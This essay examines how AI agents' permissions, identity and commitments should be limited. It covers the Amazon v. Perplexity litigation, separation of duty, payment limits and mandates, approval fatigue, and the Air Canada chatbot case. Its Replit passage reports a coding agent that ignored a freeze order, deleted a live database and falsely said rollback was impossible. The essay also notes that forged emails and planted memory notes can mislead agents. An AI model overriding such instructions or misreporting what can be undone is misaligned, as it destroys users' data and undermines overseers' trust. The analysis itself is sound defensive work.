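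Short lifetimes are still useful because a token that someone later finds in an old file is less likely to work. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer, so a short lifetime also lets a withdrawal of permission take effect sooner. For an agent that acts in seconds, though, limiting what it can do with the token matters more.

Silverlock and Microsoft differ on whether the agent's identity should expire too. Silverlock treats each run as a separate agent. Microsoft advises companies to keep one stable identity for each agent and put time limits on its roles, tokens and approvals. A stable identity makes it easier to suspend the agent or find its owner. Silverlock's approach makes it easier to tell one run from another, but a run number in each log entry would also do that.

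### When the user agrees and the site owner refuses

A file's owner decides who else may open it, and the kernel enforces the decision. An account on a shopping site has no single owner in this sense, because the customer controls the login and the company controls the server. The customer and the company may disagree about whether the customer's agent can use the account.

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have taken this disagreement to court. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant can work inside the user's Amazon account.

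Amazon objected both before and after Comet's release. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop its agents from covertly entering Amazon's sites. Amazon sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

Much of the dispute was about identification. Browsers send websites a line of text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use it to show that an agent was active. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant and still served the same customer when they browsed without it.

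According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a central question in Amazon's case against Perplexity was whether the user's consent was enough or the site's terms controlled access. In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which a company was liable for continuing to act through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order during the appeal.

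On 4 August 2026, the appeals court cancelled the order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool. On the evidence so far, the user accessed Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity did not access the servers just by sending instructions to the Assistant. Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts autonomously, directed by Perplexity's servers, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Perplexity had compared it to a browser that fills in a customer's address. The court was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

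The court decided who had accessed the servers, so it didn't need to decide whether Amazon had authorized the access. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a user's consent overrides a site owner's refusal. Smith limited the holding to these facts, left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that would count as access, and said that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

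Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the complaint (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had removed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

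Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse keeps them in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. That would protect a customer's password, but Amazon would still receive requests under the customer's login.

Amazon wants its own permission to count as a fourth set in the intersection rule. It can enforce that only if the agent has an identity that Amazon's servers can recognize.

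### Whether an agent should inherit its user's permissions

One argument for letting agents inherit their users' permissions is that Unix programs ordinarily do. An agent with those permissions can do whatever its user might need, and nobody has to predict its tasks. Perplexity similarly argued that the Assistant has no intent apart from what its user directs. The Knight First Amendment Institute told the appeals court that journalists and researchers also rely on tools that users let into their accounts, and that anti-hacking law shouldn't prohibit such tools. A separate identity lets a site owner exclude these tools, perhaps for commercial reasons. Jones Day notes that Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising.

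Security staff often take the opposite position. Michael Scott, head of security at the data-access company Immuta, argues that an agent deserves less trust than its user because it may complete a task in ways nobody anticipated when granting the permissions (Help Net Security, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*). It may also work for several employees with different permissions. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," according to MeriTalk (2026). He considers current models too immature for that without strong risk management and network protection.

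Both sides are partly right. The user's permissions are a good upper limit for an agent, because it shouldn't show employees data they can't open themselves. But the agent shouldn't get all of those permissions by default, since most tasks need only a few and agents do sometimes use permissions that their tasks don't require. The intersection rule keeps the upper limit without granting everything under it. It doesn't settle the dispute with outside sites, where the user may have good reasons for not wanting the site's owner to recognize the agent.

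### How well ownership and sessions carry over

The second view explains identity and duration best. Naming a single process owner leaves out either the user or the agent, and an expiry time does little to limit what an agent may do before then. Permissions that combine user, agent and task address both problems. In the first view's favor, the necessary tokens, logs and checks are ordinary security tools. Memory files support the third view because they can influence an agent after every permission from the original session has expired. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on tool choice because it consists mainly of practitioners' designs and opinions, without controlled comparisons.

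Vuppala suggests testing an access request three times: once with proper approval, once with the agent trying to grant access directly, and once with a connection failure after the request is saved. A longer version could compare two groups of agents over several weeks. One group would have its own accounts with fixed permissions and good logs, and the other would receive tokens limited to the permissions common to the user, agent and task. During the trial, some staff would change jobs, and the researchers would plant misleading notes in some agents' memories. Investigators would then try to determine from the logs who requested and approved each action.

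If the fixed accounts led to no more unauthorized actions than the tokens, and investigators could trace those actions just as well, ordinary process ownership would be enough. If the tokens did better without preventing much legitimate work, permissions should be tied to the task. If the planted notes caused as much harm in both groups, neither arrangement would have addressed the risk from what an agent remembers.

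## What an agent can commit people to

A user with write permission on an order table can correct a spelling mistake or order a tonne of paper. The database applies the same check to both changes. The three views disagree about whether the difference between the two changes is part of an agent's privilege or a business matter that access control can ignore.

In this section, "privilege" means authority, and a commitment is an effect that binds a principal or is costly to reverse.

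### Legal, financial and practical commitments

The invoice agent's original permissions let it make all three kinds of commitment:

| Kind | Example | Permission used | Why it is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | An email accepts Keller Paper's higher price | Sending email | Keller may have a right to the new price |
| Financial | The agent pays a false invoice for 1,840 euros | Making payments of up to 5,000 euros | The company has to get the money back from the recipient |
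| Practical | An email cancels Thursday's paper delivery | Sending email | Keller sells the paper to someone else |

One action can create several commitments. If the agent pays for goods that nobody ordered, the company loses money, and the seller may treat the payment as acceptance of the order.

### Clark and Wilson's rules for business records

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that military security models didn't suit businesses. Armies worried mainly about secrecy, but businesses worried more about fraud and mistakes in their records. Clark and Wilson took two remedies from accounting.

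The first is the well-formed transaction, which lets people change important data only through programs that keep it consistent. When the company pays Keller 1,840 euros, for example, the program reduces both the company's cash and its debt to Keller by that amount. The access rule therefore specifies a user, a program and the data the program may change for that user, whereas Lampson's matrix pairs a subject directly with an object.

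The second is separation of duty. Clark and Wilson divided a purchase into four steps: authorizing the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorizing payment. Someone who controls all four can order from a fictitious company and pay it for goods that never arrive. The books still balance, so a well-formed transaction doesn't reveal the fraud. If different people carry out the steps, they have to conspire to commit this fraud.

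Some versions of the rule depend on what someone has already done. A clerk may prepare one payment voucher and issue the cheque for another, but may not do both for the same voucher. An access matrix doesn't record who prepared which voucher, so the system needs a separate record.

ISACA, an association for auditors and security professionals, applies separation of duty to a bank's payments agent. The agent may prepare transfers and reconcile invoices, but creating suppliers, changing their account numbers, approving payments and releasing money require separate identities and human approval. By this standard, the invoice agent has too much power, because it both checks invoices and pays them. Zhu divides power similarly in his design for organizations of agents. Operators can produce drafts, but only a reviewer can authorize anyone to release them, and supervisors can see a great deal but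 change very little.

Giving each step to a different agent may not provide the same protection as giving each step to a different clerk. Two clerks have to agree to cheat, but two agents that use the same model might both act on the same forged email. A second check helps most when it uses other evidence, such as the warehouse's record of what arrived.

Clark and Wilson also required any program that accepts unchecked input from outside to turn it into valid data or reject it, whatever the input contains. People can verify this for a fixed program that extracts two numbers from an email, but nobody can currently verify it for a language model that reads the whole message.

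### What a rollback can undo

Databases limit commitment in another way. A program can group several changes into a transaction, and if one fails, the database rolls back the others. Recording a payment might require one change to the company's cash and another to its debts. If the connection breaks between them, the database restores the earlier figures, so the ledger never shows one change without the other.

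A database transaction is easy to roll back until the program commits it, making its changes permanent. After that, an administrator may have to restore a backup, which can also remove legitimate changes that other people made after the backup was made.

Neither method works outside the database. If the agent pays Keller and the ledger update then fails, rolling back the ledger doesn't return the money. The company has to compensate with a second action, such as asking Keller for a refund. Keller would probably agree, but a fraudster wouldn't, so the same payment permission can lead to a reversible commitment or a permanent loss, depending on who receives the money.

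The harness can keep more actions reversible by delaying their outside effects. It could hold emails in a queue until the bookkeeper has seen the day's payments, or schedule the payments for late afternoon. The agent would keep the same permissions, but the company would have several hours to cancel a mistake easily.

### When an automated act binds its user

Companies use signing limits to restrict what their staff can commit them to. A company might let its purchasing clerk sign orders of up to 10,000 euros and require a director's signature above that. But under the doctrine of apparent authority, a supplier can often enforce a larger order if the company made it reasonable to believe that the clerk could sign it.

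US law on automated transactions treats software as its user's tool. The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. The official comment says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. It adds that artificial intelligence might let such programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically," and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

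Section 14 of the Act, which appears in Minnesota's law as the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, has three rules:

- Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms.
- An electronic agent and a person can form a contract. The person can do so by freely taking a step that they know, or have reason to know, will make the agent complete the deal.
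- The contract law that applies to the deal determines its terms.

Suppose Keller's sales manager offers paper at 46 euros a box instead of 40, and the invoice agent replies, "We accept." If the Act applied, the company couldn't escape the contract just because no employee had read the email. It could still argue that the message wasn't a real acceptance or that Keller knew it was a mistake, because the Act leaves the ordinary rules of contract in place. The Act applies only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can show that agreement.

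The UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a comparable text in July 2024. The text covers the use of artificial intelligence in international contracts, as well as deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). In a working paper, UNCITRAL explained that people had doubted whether such contracts were valid because an autonomous system's output can be hard to trace to the will of a particular party.

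Article 7 of UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* attributes an automated system's actions to a person. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it was. If they haven't, the article attributes the action to the person who uses the system to perform it, and an unexpected outcome isn't enough on its own to change that. Other law determines the consequences of the attribution. A separate article covers unexpected actions. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

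Businesses can also settle such questions in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute had not approved them when the draft appeared in May.

### The Air Canada chatbot

A company can also owe money because of an automated statement that forms no contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, and Air Canada later refused to refund the difference.

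Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission." It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

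The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's false statement and lost money. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars.

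Business Law Today notes that this isn't a court decision, but considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. The chatbot issued no refund and changed no fare, but what it said still cost the airline money. A list of the records it could change would have missed this part of its authority.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's assistant concerned only access to Amazon's servers, so it doesn't establish when an agent's purchase or promise binds its user.

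### Limits on totals

With a limit of 5,000 euros per payment, the invoice agent can still pay out 100,000 euros in twenty payments unless the company also limits the total, as the daily cap in the agent's tightened rules does.

To enforce a daily total, the bank has to remember earlier payments. If T is the daily limit, s is the amount already paid that day and a is the new payment, the bank accepts the payment only if

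s + a ≤ T

The check and the update to s must happen together. Suppose the limit is 10,000 euros, the agent has already paid 9,000, and two requests for 900 euros arrive at once. If the bank checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to 9,900. Both go through, and the real total is 10,800. The same problem arises if two agents spend from one budget but each counts only its own payments.

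Few existing mechanisms limit cumulative effects of any kind. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism, such as access tokens, role-based rules and sandboxes, against seven requirements for authorizing agents. Limiting cumulative effects was the least covered requirement. Only two families met it even partially, whereas every other requirement had at least one family that covered it substantially.

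Their requirement concerns information, such as what an agent can infer by combining a calendar with an inbox. The comparison with money is only an analogy, but in both cases checking each call separately misses the problem. Money is easier to limit because payments add up in a single unit and banks already enforce daily limits. Nobody has an equally simple way to add up what an agent has learned.

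Surapani and colleagues also describe an agent that buys a flight for $847 under a limit of $1,500. They consider accumulation a low risk because there is only one payment, but if the confirmation is lost and the agent retries, the total could reach $1,694. A limit on the whole task would stop the second payment.

Zhu's design includes such a limit. Each task has a budget, and an agent that exceeds it loses the powers granted for that task.

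Promises are much harder to total than payments. If the company buys 2,000 boxes a year, accepting Keller's increase of 6 euros a box costs it 12,000 euros a year, but the email contains neither the quantity nor the total. Each later payment could also stay well below the bank's limit. To count the commitment when the agent makes it, the company would need the agent to use an order form with fields for price, quantity and end date.

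### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in September 2025, puts some of this information in a signed record called a mandate. In the original design, a cart mandate records the user's approval of specific goods at a specific price. An intent mandate covers purchases that the agent makes later, when the user isn't present. It sets conditions such as the kind of goods, a maximum price and an expiry date.

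With an intent mandate, the bookkeeper could authorize the agent to buy up to 40 boxes of printer paper before the end of June, at no more than 46 euros each. The agent could then spend at most 1,840 euros. The signature would let the seller and the payment company detect any later change to these terms, and the record would help settle any dispute over what the bookkeeper had authorized.

A bank credential shows that the agent may pay. A mandate also shows what the payment is for, so it comes closer to describing a commitment. Someone still has to record how much of the mandate the agent has used. Otherwise, the agent could present the same valid mandate to two sellers and buy 80 boxes.

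Surapani and colleagues distinguish proving that someone's key signed a record, which can be done reliably, from proving that the person understood and intended what followed, which remains an open problem. If the bookkeeper meant ordinary office paper and the agent bought a more expensive kind within the limit, the purchase would be wrong even though the mandate was valid.

Mandates cover purchases. An agent with free use of an email account could still promise a refund or cancel a delivery without one.

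### Human approval and fatigue

The most common proposal for consequential actions is to ask a person first. Surapani and colleagues would require fresh approval for payments, deletions, changes to permissions, messages to outsiders and new software releases. They would let low-risk reading go ahead with only a log entry.

Under this rule, almost everything the invoice agent does would need approval. If it handles 60 invoices in a morning, with a payment and a confirmation for each, the bookkeeper receives 120 requests. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them takes 40 minutes. If one request in a thousand is fraudulent, the bookkeeper sees one about every eight working days, after approving nearly a thousand legitimate ones.

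People can easily stop reading approval requests under such conditions. The 93 percent approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite for one coding agent doesn't show how many bad requests the users caught. The users could have refused exactly the bad requests, if those made up 7 percent of the total, or they could have refused requests at random, which would be dangerous. To find out which, researchers would have to plant requests they know are bad.

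Too many approval requests can also lead people to grant standing approval, which removes the check. With too few, a request may arrive after the agent has already taken an irreversible step. Surapani and colleagues describe the right balance as an unresolved research question.

They also recommend more informative approval requests. The bookkeeper learns very little from "Allow this payment?" A useful request from the agent would show that the payment is for 4,900 euros, that the receiving account appears in today's email but not in Keller's file, and that the ledger has no matching order. The bookkeeper could then approve the payment once, correct the amount or refuse.

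Another option is to combine routine requests. The bookkeeper could review one list of the morning's payments, with the total at the bottom and any mismatches at the top. This takes less time and reveals patterns that are hard to see in separate requests, such as twenty payments to one new account. But the bookkeeper would give each payment less attention, so the bank's own limits would still matter.

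Requiring approval limits what the agent does, but under rules like those of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the company may still be bound by a commitment the agent makes without approval.

### The Replit database

Telling an agent in writing to ask first is a weaker safeguard than a system that requires approval. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to make changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, including records of more than a thousand business executives.

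Lemkin's instruction was text in the agent's context, and no rule in the database enforced it, so the database accepted the command. If the agent's account had had read-only access to the live database, the same command would have failed, however the model interpreted "freeze." Replit's remedies included separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent's experiments would affect only the development copy. The PocketOS deletion the following year showed that this separation also depends on keeping live credentials out of the agent's reach.

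The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data, so the deletion was less of a commitment than it first appeared. The incident also shows why it isn't safe to rely on an agent's own account of what it can undo when deciding what to do next.

Surapani and colleagues add that relying on instructions or training alone leaves no reliable record of decisions to allow or refuse actions. They still value training because a model that proposes fewer unauthorized actions leaves fewer for the outside checks to catch.

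### Whether commitment belongs to privilege

Supporters of the first view can answer that commitment is a matter for lawyers and accountants. A payroll program commits a company to large payments every month, and nobody expects the operating system to apply employment law. Clark and Wilson's rules are their best precedent, since businesses used fixed programs and separation of duties to control commitments long before AI agents existed. The Replit case and the payment limit calculation also support this view, because ordinary controls outside the model would have prevented the deletion and would cap the spending.

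The payroll program, however, makes only the kinds of commitment its programmers and managers planned. An agent that can write freely to suppliers can also make commitments nobody planned. Under the second view, mandates and order forms partly solve this by stating what a task may commit the company to. They work for commitments that people can describe in advance.

The third view gives the most complete account of the problem, because the same permission to send text can result in a courtesy, a contract or a claim for damages. The evidence for it is mostly legal, and shows who may be held responsible for an agent's commitments but not how often agents make commitments that nobody wanted.

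A trial could measure that by having agents do a company's purchasing for several weeks, using simulated money and actors as suppliers. Beforehand, one team would use only the agents' permissions to predict what commitments the agents would make and the greatest possible loss. A second team would make the same predictions, but would also consider what each message could commit the company to and how much each action would cost to reverse. Afterward, lawyers who hadn't seen the predictions would decide which messages bound the company, and accountants would work out the cost of undoing the agents' other actions.

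If the first team's predictions were as accurate as the second's, companies could leave commitment out of their records of privilege. The two teams might well agree about payments, where a bank limit that includes a total already shows the most an agent can spend, but they would be more likely to disagree about email.
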